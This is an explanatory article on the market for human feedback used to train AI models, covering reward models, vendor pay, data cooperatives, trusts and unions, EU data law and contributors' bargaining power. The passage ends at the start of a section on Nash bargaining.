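# Data cooperatives, data trusts and worker collectives as suppliers of human feedback for AI

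## Human feedback and the market that supplies it

Human feedback consists of people's judgements about the output of an AI model, such as which of two answers is better, how good a single answer is, or what a good answer should contain. Developers, the organisations that build chatbots and other AI models, use these judgements to train and test their models. They buy most of their paid feedback from vendors, companies that recruit people, pay them by the hour or task, and sell the results. The people who give the judgements are called contributors, and those who work for vendors are nearly always individual contractors. Contributors could also supply feedback jointly through data cooperatives, data trusts and worker collectives.

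### From a prompt to a reward model

In the simplest task, a contributor writes a request to a model (a prompt), or receives one that somebody else wrote, then reads two answers and marks a preference on a scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Early work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an eight-point scale, which rules out a tie because it has no midpoint. In a longer conversation, the contributor may compare two answers at every turn, and the conversation normally continues from the one they chose. The developer ends up with preference data, which records each prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

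The preferred answer only has to be better than the other one, and a model can learn something even when both are wrong. Anthropic's researchers, like other teams, also discarded much of the detail on the scale by reducing each mark to a win or a loss before training on it.

Developers collect choices because nobody has expressed what people want from a chatbot as a formula that a computer could maximise. Lambert adds the practical reason that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

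A developer cannot ask a person about every answer that a model produces during training. It therefore trains a second model, a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The most common design, according to an earlier version of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is the Bradley-Terry reward model. It gives each answer a score, r, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

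P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that a contributor would choose A about 73% of the time, because 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of two points gives about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

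Training adjusts the scores to make the choices contributors recorded as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. If A scores one point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the contributor chose A and 1.31 when they chose B. The correction is proportional to the probability of the answer they did not choose, which is 0.27 if they chose A and 0.73 if they chose B, so a judgement that contradicts the reward model leads to a correction almost three times as large as one that agrees with it. If 73 contributors out of 100 prefer A and 27 prefer B, the best fit is again a gap of about one point, whether those 27 people made a mistake or wanted something different.

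Once the reward model predicts well, the developer trains the main model to produce answers that score highly. This training changes the main model's answers, so older preference data becomes less useful. Lambert reports that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, which researchers call "on-policy". A developer therefore cannot collect years' worth of comparisons in advance. Meta, for example, collected preference data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

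### What developers were buying in 2026

Vendors still sell comparisons, but developers have also spent heavily on grading criteria written by experts. A computer can run a program to see whether it works, or compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, and the developer can train on the result without asking anyone. It cannot check financial analysis or advertising copy this way, so developers need criteria from experts. For a Verge feature that Longreads summarised, Josh Dzieza spoke with more than 30 people who do this kind of data work. He reported that AI companies were together paying professionals billions of dollars to write such criteria.

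A contributor on such a project may write a request, an ideal answer and a rubric, which is a checklist of what makes an answer good. For a question about ending a tenancy, the rubric might give one point for the correct notice period and another for a warning that the tenant can contest it. One of Dzieza's interviewees described a project where each task took several hours. Some projects accept only "stumpers", requests that the developer's model gets wrong. On others, groups of lawyers or bankers act out a fictional company, with its own email accounts and calendars, and write a hundred or more documents that a model will later have to navigate.

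A rubric stays useful longer than a comparison of two particular answers, because a person or a model can use the rubric to grade any number of later answers to the same request.

Developers collect feedback from ordinary users almost entirely outside the market. ChatGPT has shown people two answers and asked which is better, other chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the image generator Midjourney trains on the pictures its users pick. Lambert notes that developers train on these clicks for some applications and only use them to compare models for others. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) describes an implicit exchange in which a company offers a free or subsidised service and takes rights over its users' data through the terms of service.

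AI feedback, in which a model makes the same kinds of judgement as a person would, seems to be most widely used for comparisons. Lambert writes that many new teams skip human data and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models because collecting judgements from people takes so much money and organisation. Lambert also expects AI to take over more of the process. It is unclear how far this has gone at the largest developers, since Lambert describes the exact balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models as "unknown".

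A model can grade against rubrics more easily than it can write them, since the developer is paying for knowledge that its model lacks. Lambert says the other main demand for human data is for writing prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do. That limit moves as models improve. A linguist Dzieza interviewed used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 she or he struggled to submit even one because the model kept finding the right papers, and the project then ended.

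Simulated workplaces are another possible substitute. In a funding announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), chief executive of the vendor Mercor, reports that the company bought Deeptune, whose team had recreated hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. Some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback in certain settings, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting on Mercor's finances. Developers have less reason to look for a substitute for users' clicks, which cost them very little and record what real users chose.

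Vendors' revenue was rising steeply throughout, so AI feedback had not eliminated demand for human feedback. But revenue is a poor measure of the share of judgements that still come from people, because developers may be buying fewer hours at higher rates.

### The chain from developer to contributor

A purchase begins with a contract between the developer and the vendor, and a long document of instructions that sets priorities and covers awkward cases. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract of about $500,000 runs for six weeks, and the vendor delivers a batch each week. The two sides use the first weeks to settle what the developer wants, and the developer expects to discard more of these early batches than of later ones. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model.

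Lambert describes vendors of human feedback repeatedly delivering what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Vendors also ration their workers, favouring customers with large budgets and influential names. Developers that want mathematicians or programmers must book them weeks ahead.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the middlemen that recruit professionals for developers such as OpenAI and Meta. Workers can also reach these middlemen through other firms. One woman in Dzieza's feature answered a LinkedIn post from a firm called Crossing Hurdles and was taken to a Mercor page, where an AI interviewed her. Some weeks later she received an offer and signed a contract that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Other workers then reviewed her project's output.

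Foody announced in November 2026 that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion and had more than five million experts in its network. Dzieza reported earlier that year that, by the company's own count, around 30,000 of them worked each week. Even allowing for growth between the two counts, Mercor has far more people to call on than it uses in a given week.

Mercor has few customers by comparison. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* put the company's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

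Other vendors are similar in size. Handshake began as a job site for college graduates. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that its gross revenue from AI training had reached an annual rate of nearly $1 billion. Surge AI took in more than $1 billion in 2024, according to a company profile by AI Engineer, and its founder estimated in 2025 that it worked with more than one million contractors.

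Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that the price of commissioned data typically consists of the expert's hourly rate plus a charge for the vendor's coordination and quality checks. 茄子 reports that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contributors and that its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. On revenue of $614 million, that comes to roughly $410 million for contributors and $200 million for the vendor. If contributors took over the vendor's job and the developer paid the same price, they could gain at most the vendor's third, and they would have to cover recruitment, checking and sales out of it. Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 56% by 2030, which would leave at most 44% of revenue for contributors if their pay remains a direct cost.

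Hourly pay depends mainly on the profession. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives rates recruiters advertised in October 2026. Dzieza's examples are somewhat older and come from the lower-paid end of the market.

| Work | Hourly rate in US dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights law | up to 400 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physics | 170 | PYMNTS |
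| Software engineering | up to 120 | PYMNTS |
| Copywriting | from 45 | Dzieza |
| Tagging Instagram videos | 21, later 16 | Dzieza |

Actual earnings can be much lower than the hourly rate. Many remote workers in Europe and the United States who train language models are not paid for their own training, meetings or breaks, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. A copywriter paid $45 an hour who works one unpaid hour for every three paid ones earns about $34 per hour worked.

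Pay also differs for similar work, but confidentiality agreements make it hard to compare vendors. People who joined Mercor when it began recruiting heavily in 2025 told Dzieza that it paid better than its rivals, but without comparable figures. The clearest gap is within Mercor. In November 2025 the company ended a project for Meta on which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos at $21 an hour, then invited them to a new project that turned out to be the same job at $16, and thousands joined. Because the work was the same, the $21 rate is unlikely to have reflected what the tags were worth to Meta.

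### What contributors do not know or control

Contributors usually know the developer only as "the client" and the project by a codename. If they work out who the client is, their contract forbids them from telling anyone, including colleagues. They may not know the purpose of the work either. One former tutor in Dzieza's feature marked, to the millisecond, where people started and stopped speaking in short recordings. He assumed he was helping a chatbot converse more naturally, but he did not know.

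Secrecy also has a commercial effect, because contributors who cannot prove what work they have done cannot use it to ask for higher pay. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that for developers "this silence is like their pricing power".

Workers also cannot tell how long the work will last. For example, when a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry, a vendor hires chemists. They produce a batch of data, and the project stops while the developer tests the effect. The developer may then ask for organic chemists only, or move to another vendor. If new instructions make each task slower than the vendor had estimated, the vendor cuts pay or presses people to hurry. Vendors often get little notice themselves, so they keep people on call without promising them anything. In an essay that Longreads (2026) excerpted, a screenwriter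 says that four platforms hired and dismissed her on seven projects between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible.

Contributors have even less control over later uses. They sell their hours, and the developer keeps the data, which it can copy and reuse at least until the data goes stale. Lambert mentions limits on reuse, such as a ban on releasing the resulting artifacts openly, but these are terms between vendor and developer. A contributor who does not know the client's name has no practical way to track how the data is used later.

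In the wider data market, only seven of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined paid the people who had created the data. But many of the deals covered existing material, such as news articles and Reddit posts, whereas people who give feedback at least receive a wage.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, suggested to Dzieza that people who produce data may need union-like organisations with some form of collective ownership, so that large buyers cannot play them off against one another. For human feedback, contributors would organise as a cooperative, trust or union and supply their judgements on common terms. This might change the price and quality of feedback, whose preferences it represents and who is accountable for it.

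## Cooperatives, trusts and unions: who decides and who must answer

Suppose a developer wants 60,000 comparisons to train one chatbot, 60 from each of 1,000 raters. If a vendor runs the project, each rater individually accepts or declines the work, and the vendor decides everything else. If the raters organise, a person or body has to respond to the developer on behalf of them all. This steward is the manager, trustee or representative who makes decisions about pooled data for the contributors.

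Cooperatives, trusts and unions differ in who owns or controls the data, who votes, what duty the steward owes, and what contributors can do if they are wronged.

| Form | Who controls the data | Who votes | Steward's duty | What a wronged contributor can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative | Members own the organisation and set the rules for the pool; each keeps the rights in their own data | Members, normally with one vote each | Serve the cooperative as a whole and follow its rules | Vote against the board, leave, or sue under the membership contract |
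| Data trust | Trustees hold the data, or rights over it, within the limits of a trust deed | Nobody, unless the deed gives beneficiaries a vote | Loyalty to the beneficiaries alone | Ask a court to remove the trustees or make them pay |
| Data union | Members keep their data and give the union a mandate to negotiate | Members, on the mandate and usually on the deal | Stay within the mandate and put members' interests first | Cancel the mandate, leave, or sue for breach of it |
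| Trade union | Usually the vendor or developer, under the work contract | Members, on leaders and often on agreements | Represent members fairly, as labour law requires | Vote against the leaders, or complain to a court or labour authority |

*Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) distinguishes between cooperatives, trusts and data unions in much the same way. Duties and remedies depend on national law, so the last two columns describe the usual position in English-speaking countries.

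The differences matter most when the raters disagree. Say the chatbot will screen job applicants and the price is good. Six hundred raters want to accept, but 400 object to the purpose.

In the cooperative, a majority vote commits the organisation to the contract, but it cannot make the 400 do the rating. The cooperative can deliver 36,000 comparisons from its willing members or ask the developer to ban hiring uses. Members have less power against their own directors than "democratic" suggests, because English company law makes directors answerable to the organisation rather than to each member. A member who suspects a director took a fee from the developer therefore normally needs majority support, or a court's permission to sue in the organisation's name.

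Trustees would first check the deed. If it rules out employment decisions, they must refuse, even though 600 beneficiaries want the money. If it doesn't address them, the trustees must judge what serves the beneficiaries as a whole. A single rater who suspects a secret fee can take the trustees to court without persuading the other 999.

A data union would present a demand to the developer, such as a higher price or a ban on using the data for hiring, and each member would then accept or refuse the result. Its bargaining power comes from members refusing together. A trade union would more likely negotiate with the vendor over pay, notice and unpaid training. It could also ask for limits on how the developer uses the ratings, though it would never hold that data itself.

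Mendonça and colleagues distinguish cooperatives from data unions mainly by whether they focus on their own members or on outside parties. A cooperative's members share a pool of data, so most of its rules cover their dealings with one another: who may use the pool, for what purpose, and who benefits. It could work without an outside buyer, for example if patients pooled their health records to learn about their own illness. A data union needs someone to negotiate with because its purpose is to reach an agreement.

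Raters don't fit this division well. They have little use for 60,000 comparisons of a developer's answers unless they want to train their own model. A feedback cooperative would have to bargain like a union from the start, and its internal work would mainly be dividing income and checking quality.

An organisation's name is poor evidence of its form. Mendonça and colleagues give the Mayo Clinic's Data Trust as their example of a trust, but Chute and colleagues, who presented that system in 2010, called it a "warehouse" of biomedical data in their title. A hospital may manage its own records very well under strict rules, but its patients have no trustee to take to court.

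### Trustees and mediators

In *Bottom-up Data Trusts*, Delacroix and Lawrence (2019) argue that individual consent is weak because one person facing a large company can only accept its terms or go without the service. They propose that people pool the legal rights they hold over their personal data and have a trustee exercise those rights for the group. People would choose among many trusts, some cautious and others willing to share data for, say, medical research, and could switch later. The trusts are "bottom-up" because the people the data concerns set the terms, rather than the organisation that collected it.

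The Data Trusts Initiative (2020) adds that many people lack the time, resources and expertise to exercise their data rights. A trustee acting for 1,000 raters could request copies of all their records from the vendor and compare the replies, learning more than any single rater could. But Delacroix and Lawrence designed their trusts mainly for data that companies gather as people go about their lives, whereas raters produce data to order and for pay. The rights in the trust concern records that already exist, so they give the trustee no say over the price of future work.

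Lanier and Weyl (2018) start from price. In *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, they propose "mediators of individual data", groups that would negotiate royalties or wages for their members, promote quality standards, and handle accounts, legal work and payments. A collective supplier of feedback would regularly do similar work. But Lanier and Weyl let each mediator write its own rules, so one might hold a vote on every contract while three founders run another. Delacroix and Lawrence say more about why the person in charge would remain loyal, and they rely on courts that already know how to discipline trustees.

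Both proposals assume that contributors have something to hand over. For ratings, that assumption needs checking.

### What there is to own in a preference label

The answers in a preference record usually come from the developer's own model. The rater adds only a choice between them, A or B, and nobody would pay for the choices without the answers. Raters therefore cannot simply take their comparisons to a rival developer. A collective could assemble complete records if its members wrote the prompts and compared answers from freely available models, but these records would be worth less to a developer training a different model.

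Contracts usually settle who owns a rater's work before the question reaches a court. Freelance contracts commonly assign all rights in the work to the vendor or its client, so a rater who has signed such a contract has no rights from that project left to put into a cooperative or trust. To have rights to license, the collective must either contract directly with the developer or persuade the vendor to change the clause.

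Copyright law does little to settle who owns feedback when the contract doesn't specify it. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that copyright requires at least a minimum of creativity. A preference for one answer over another hardly meets that standard, but a lawyer's rubric or a model answer probably does. People who write grading criteria therefore give up more when they sign a clause assigning their copyright than people who compare answers.

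The whole set of 60,000 comparisons might have some protection in the EU, where a special right covers databases whose contents took substantial investment to obtain, verify or present. But in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the EU's Court of Justice excluded money spent on creating the data, which would seem to exclude the cost of having raters produce comparisons. The cost of checking them might still count. The right belongs to whoever made that investment, which today is the vendor but could be a collective that organised its own checks.

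Data protection law gives contributors stronger rights, at least in Europe. In *EDPS v. SRB* (2025), shareholders and creditors had sent comments to an EU agency, which replaced their names with code numbers and passed the comments to a consultancy. The Court of Justice treated a personal opinion as information about the person who holds it. By the same reasoning, a record that rater 417 preferred answer B is probably personal data about rater 417, as long as somebody can connect the number to a name.

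The court added that the same comments may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify who wrote them. This makes the rights awkward for raters to use, because the vendor or collective that keeps the list of names has to honour them, but the developer that trains the model may not have to if it receives only numbers. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU governments want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for replacing names with codes. The treatment of code numbers is therefore likely to remain important.

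Contributors cannot sell these rights or permanently give them away. The preamble to the EU's 2022 Data Governance Act describes them as personal rights that people cannot waive. A steward can use them only as each rater's representative, and a rater can withdraw that authority. This weakens the bargaining power of Delacroix and Lawrence's trust, because the trustee cannot promise a developer that all 1,000 raters will stay in. It also protects raters from a careless or dishonest trustee.

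A collective, then, mostly controls the delivery of ratings. It can set conditions while it holds the ratings and has promised them to nobody. Once the developer has a copy, the collective depends on the contract and on any rights its members kept.

### Data cooperatives in EU law

Under the Data Governance Act, the members of a data cooperative are individuals with rights in personal data, one-person businesses or small and medium-sized firms, and its main objectives are to support them in exercising their rights over data. It helps them make informed choices before they consent, gives them a place to discuss the purposes and conditions of data processing, and negotiates terms for them. Freelance raters easily qualify as members. The definition does not require one member, one vote, but Mendonça and colleagues would not call an organisation without democratic control a data cooperative,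 whatever its legal status.

The Data Governance Act places these services among "data intermediation services", which connect people who have data with those who want to use it. A provider must notify a national authority and run the service through a separate legal entity. It may use the data only to make it available to users. It must also keep a log of its activity, give people a way to withdraw consent, and act in their best interest when it helps them exercise their rights.

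The authority can fine a provider or close its service, and anyone may ask it to investigate a provider. According to the Act's preamble, the provider has a fiduciary duty, a duty of loyalty like a trustee's, but liability for damage depends on contracts and national law. A rater who lost money through a steward's bad deal could therefore complain to the authority under the Act, but would have to seek compensation under a contract or national law.

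It is unclear whether these rules would cover a feedback cooperative. An intermediation service must aim to establish commercial relationships between an "undetermined number" of people with data and users of it, so a closed group of 1,000 raters with one customer may not qualify. The Act also excludes some businesses that transform other people's data, add substantial value and license the result. A cooperative that sold a finished reward model would resemble those businesses more than an intermediary. If it did count as an intermediary, the ban on using the data for other purposes would make it hard to train the reward model.

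The Data Governance Act's definition of data cooperatives was still in force at the start of December 2026, but its repeal was under negotiation. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed merging the Act into another law, the Data Act, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 29 May 2026, would repeal the Act and replace compulsory notification with a voluntary register. Providers that joined the register would still be bound by the best-interest duty and have to keep an activity log. The draft redefines intermediation services and adds no separate definition of data cooperatives, so a cooperative that chose to register would do so like any other intermediary.

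That would remove a legal label, but a small cooperative might gain from the rest of the change. The drafters considered the present rules "overly stringent for service providers to find a sustainable financial model". Their proposal would let intermediaries sell additional services, with fewer conditions for small firms, and would drop the exclusion for businesses that add value to data. A cooperative that checks and packages its members' ratings would fit the proposed rules better than the current ones. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* (2026) that the merger risks weakening safeguards before anyone has tried the existing framework in practice.

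The text may still change. Two committees of the European Parliament included new rules on intermediation in their draft in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The member states' governments announced their position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations between the two must wait for Parliament's position, due in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

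### From the rater to the trained model

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain their conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge them, and they may face consequences. A collective that supplies feedback would need such a relationship at each step between the rater and the finished chatbot.

A steward answers to the raters who are its members or beneficiaries. Depending on which form in the table it takes, they can vote, go to court or cancel its mandate, but they need information to do any of these. If a developer bound a steward to the same secrecy as vendors' workers, the steward could not tell 1,000 raters what it had agreed to. Mendonça and colleagues recognise the general difficulty of informing a cooperative's members about outside agreements without revealing sensitive details. For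 raters, those details may be the buyer's identity and the model's purpose. One remedy is for a small committee of elected members to sign the confidentiality agreement and read the whole contract, though the other raters then have to trust the committee.

A contract governs the relationship between the steward and the developer. Normally only the parties can sue over a breach, so a rater who discovers one depends on the steward to act. The contract can give individual raters the right to enforce certain terms, and a careful collective would ask for this in case the steward does nothing.

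The collective has no direct access to anything inside the developer's company. Unless someone there records which training runs used which batches, even an honest developer cannot say where the 60,000 comparisons went. The comparisons influence the reward model and, through it, the chatbot, whose answers may become training material for its successor. A contract that restricts only "the data" arguably does not cover anything after the reward model, because nothing later in the sequence contains the ratings. The restriction has to name the reward model and the models trained with it.

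An employer that uses the developer's chatbot to screen job applicants has no contract with the raters. The collective can require the developer to ban hiring uses in its terms of service, but it then relies on the developer to enforce that ban against a paying customer.

### What survives copying and training

A collective can ask for five kinds of terms: limits on what the data may be used for, reports, audits, a right to withdraw data, and a right to stop supplying it. Some of these terms remain much more effective than others once the developer has copied the data and trained on it.

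A purpose limit in the contract might allow the developer to use the comparisons for one named chatbot and nothing else. The raters cannot see a breach from outside, because a second chatbot trained on their judgements would not repeat anything they wrote. It would give somewhat different answers, which could have many explanations. The supplier can hide a few invented records in each delivery, and if these turn up in a dataset that another company is selling, the supplier has good evidence of a leak. This method cannot detect private training runs, so evidence of those would have to come from the developer's files or from an employee who discloses it.

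Even with proof, a court has to estimate the loss, and the market value of 60,000 comparisons may be small compared with what the developer gained. The contract can set a sum in advance, within national legal limits on penalties.

The developer could send the collective a quarterly list of the models it trained on members' ratings. These reports are inexpensive, but they prove little because the developer writes them. However, they make later evidence more useful. If an employee reveals an undeclared use, the collective can point to a specific false statement in a report. Without the reports, the two sides might argue for years over what the developer had promised.

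**Audit.** An independent auditor could compare the developer's reports with its access logs and training records. Of the five terms, only this one gives outsiders direct evidence about past training, but the auditor will probably miss any copy an engineer made on a system without logs. Audits work better when the developer and the collective agree, before the first delivery, where the data will be stored and who can open it. A developer will worry that an auditor might learn its training methods, so the collective may have to accept a report that gives only a yes or no on each term.

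Workers can use individual data rights as a modest audit that needs no permission from the buyer. Uber drivers requested their personal data to defend their rights as workers, according to Turki's November 2026 report under *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German site netzpolitik.org. Raters could use similar requests to ask a vendor what data it holds about them and to whom it sent that data. Drivers had an advantage because the platform managed them individually and held their trip records. A developer that knows raters only by number might have no duty to reply. Turki also describes a study in which the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the Commission's proposals would weaken employees' data protection rights.

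When a rater withdraws, the developer can delete their records, but this doesn't change the reward model or chatbot already trained with them. To remove the rater's influence, the developer has to retrain both without those records or use techniques that approximate retraining.

Compliance is hard to check because one rater's withdrawal may barely change the reward model. Suppose all 1,000 raters judged the same pair of answers, with 730 preferring A and 270 preferring B. The score gap that best fits these choices is the natural logarithm of 730/270, or about 0.995. If one person who preferred B withdraws and the developer retrains the model, the gap becomes ln(730/269), or about 0.998. Nobody could detect that change from the chatbot's behaviour, so the rater would never know whether the developer had kept its word.

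If 200 people who preferred B withdraw together, the gap grows to ln(730/70), or about 2.34, and the reward model's predicted share of people who prefer A rises from 73% to 91%. A change of that size might be noticeable, but it would move the model away from the views of the people who left. Raters who withdraw because they object to what a chatbot has become can therefore make it worse by their own standards.

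Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. Consent might also come to matter much less. Rudl reports that the governments' position would let companies train AI on personal data where they have a "legitimate interest", with a right for people to object. A developer that relied on this ground would not need the raters' consent, so they would have none to withdraw. A contractual right to withdraw would be unaffected, which is one reason for a collective to include one in its contracts.

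Authorities have sometimes required companies to delete the models themselves. In a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the photo app company Everalbum had to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in a 2024 opinion that authorities can order a company to delete a model it developed with unlawfully processed data. Both remedies depend on a public authority and a breach of public law. A collective that sued over a broken contract would more likely receive damages than an order to delete a chatbot trained only in small part on its 60,000 comparisons.

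The collective can terminate future supply without proof or a court. Because developers need fresh comparisons throughout training, a stoppage can begin to hurt a developer within weeks if it has no other supplier. Whether it has one is a question of bargaining power. Termination does not affect data already delivered, and it works less well for rubrics, which stay useful for longer. Still, the threat of termination may make a developer file accurate reports and admit auditors.

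A collective could avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the ratings, training the reward model itself, and charging the developer a fee to have answers scored. It could then keep its own record of every use, apply a member's withdrawal at the next retraining, and switch the service off. The preamble to the Data Governance Act mentions a related arrangement, in which data is processed inside a protected space and no personal data goes to third parties.

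The service would have considerable drawbacks. Training a chatbot can require a very large number of scores, so the service would have to be fast and reliable. The developer would also have to show an outsider the answers of an unreleased model. The developer could use the scores it bought to train an imitation of the reward model. The contract would need to forbid this, which would be another term the collective could not easily check.

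### Whether bargaining makes developers answerable

Some hope that collective supply would build accountability into AI, because a developer that needs contributors' agreement has to explain itself to them. The claim has some merit when measured against Bovens's three parts of accountability. Individual raters currently have nobody to question and can impose no consequences except by leaving. A collective with reporting terms, an auditor and the ability to stop deliveries could question the developer and impose consequences. Its leverage would be greatest while the developer still wanted more data, and it would lose most of that leverage after the last delivery.

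People other than the contributors also have reason to ask questions. The job applicants in the example have more at stake than the raters, but they have no vote in any of the four organisations. If 600 raters accept the developer's price and agree to keep the purpose secret, bargaining has worked as it should, but outsiders still don't know what the ratings are for. A collective could bargain for public reporting or for limits that protect other people. Its legal form doesn't require this unless the founders write such aims into the rules or the trust deed, and members may have to accept lower pay in exchange.

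A second objection is that stewards may escape their members' control. Michels used evidence from European socialist parties and trade unions in *Political Parties* (1911) to argue that even organisations committed to democracy come to be ruled by a few leaders, because leaders acquire knowledge and contacts that members lack. Mendonça and colleagues see a similar risk as data cooperatives grow. Direct votes become slow, so the cooperative adds elected councils, which dilute each member's voice.

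The dilution can be large. If the 1,000 raters are divided into 25 groups of 40 and each group elects one delegate, 13 delegates form a majority of the council. Each can be elected with 21 votes, so 273 members can carry a decision against the other 727. If only half of each group votes, 143 members are enough. Turnout seems likely to be low, because raters may work on a project for only a few weeks.

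Because there are so few large buyers, a steward may depend on two or three customers and has a strong reason to keep them content. Members are many, and each has little to gain from reading a contract closely. The steward may therefore be willing to disappoint members slightly to avoid angering a customer.

Delacroix and Lawrence would answer that people can leave a bad trust for a better one. That gives a steward who needs members for the next contract a reason to treat them well, but members who leave cannot take back the comparisons that a developer has already used. Members also cannot credibly threaten to leave where only one collective deals with the large developers.

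Trust law does better on this point than organisations governed by member votes, because a single determined beneficiary can bring a case and the court can demand the accounts. It works well against secret fees and conflicts of interest. It is much less useful against a trustee who honestly accepted too low a price, because courts seldom second-guess a reasonable business judgement. Members of a cooperative or data union can dismiss a steward for accepting too low a price, if they know what the price was.

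A sensible design would therefore combine the two, with elected stewards serving fixed terms, a duty of loyalty that any single member can enforce, a ban on payments from developers to stewards, and an elected committee with access to the contracts. Each safeguard takes time, which the collective has to pay for out of the revenue that is supposed to make joining worthwhile.

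## What gives a collective seller bargaining power

Whether contributors earn anything extra by selling together depends on what the developer would do if the deliveries stopped.

### The argument from cheap copying

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) starts from the fact that information costs almost nothing to copy. In a competitive market, sellers undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of supplying one more unit, which for information is close to zero. A newspaper that spends $50,000 on an investigation cannot recover the money at that price. Producers of information have therefore always relied on something that limits competition, such as copyright, secrecy, public funding or a monopoly. The difficulty of extracting useful knowledge from large amounts of text has also protected them.

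AI now lets anyone with a good model extract what is useful from public information much more easily, but the people who gain most are those with enough capital to act on what they learn. Vincent, Prewitt and Li expect this advantage to compound, and they call the extreme case, in which one or a few actors control most wealth and information, a "capital singularity". Meanwhile, producers of information have less reason to publish it, so the models run short of new material. Vincent, Prewitt and Li propose that producers appoint trusted representatives, who would keep information out of public reach and release it to AI companies on negotiated terms. They doubt that regulation could solve the problem instead, because AI companies have political influence and rules don't apply across borders. They also doubt that openly available models could, because using them profitably still takes capital.

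This is a position paper, and its claims about concentration are forecasts. The claim that producers get little of the money has better support. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examines 73 publicly known data deals and finds only six that mention a revenue share for the people who made the data. But 57 of the deals did not disclose a price, so the undisclosed terms may be better than the disclosed ones. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe journalists at Le Monde as a clear exception, because their union won them 25% of the revenue from the newspaper's AI deals.

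Vincent, Prewitt and Li write mainly about journalists, researchers and creative professionals. They list "data work" among the activities that a bargaining coalition should cover, but do not analyse it. Their first premise fits raters badly. Raters sell hours they haven't worked yet, and nobody can copy a judgement that hasn't been made. Competition among raters therefore pushes the price down to what they could earn elsewhere, which is low but not zero. Raters also get paid as they work, whereas a newspaper pays its reporters before it earns revenue from their reporting. If pay falls too far, raters leave and the developer notices. The argument about the imbalance between a few large buyers and many small sellers does apply to raters.

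### Data as labor

Vincent, Prewitt and Li build on an older proposal called "data as labor". In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argued that companies should pay for data as work instead of treating it as a by-product of online services that they may collect for free. They attributed the lack of payment partly to monopsony, the power of a buyer with few rivals to hold down what it pays.

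Most of the paper is about unpaid users, but some of its evidence comes from paid data work. Dube and colleagues randomly varied the pay for tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and found that the elasticity of labour supply was well below one, meaning that a 10% pay cut drove away fewer than 10% of the workers. In the standard theory, a buyer who faces an elasticity of e pays a fraction e/(1 + e) of what the last hour of work is worth to it. At an elasticity of one, workers get half of that value, and at 0.5 they get a third. Thousands of people rejoined Mercor's tagging project at lower pay, which is consistent with a low elasticity. Lawyers and physicists, who have other well-paid work, may be much quicker to leave.

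Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues hoped that competition, government and a "data labor union" would together counter the buyers' power. Their union would be a gateway that companies had to use to reach members' data, so it could enforce a strike by blocking access. For raters, the vendor's recruitment and login system already serves as that gateway, and the vendor controls it.

### A worked bargain

*A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes how researchers have used Nash bargaining to set prices for data. Each side's gain is the difference between what it would have with a deal and what it would have without one, and the solution is the price that maximizes the product of the two gains. When both sides care only about money, they split the joint gain equally.

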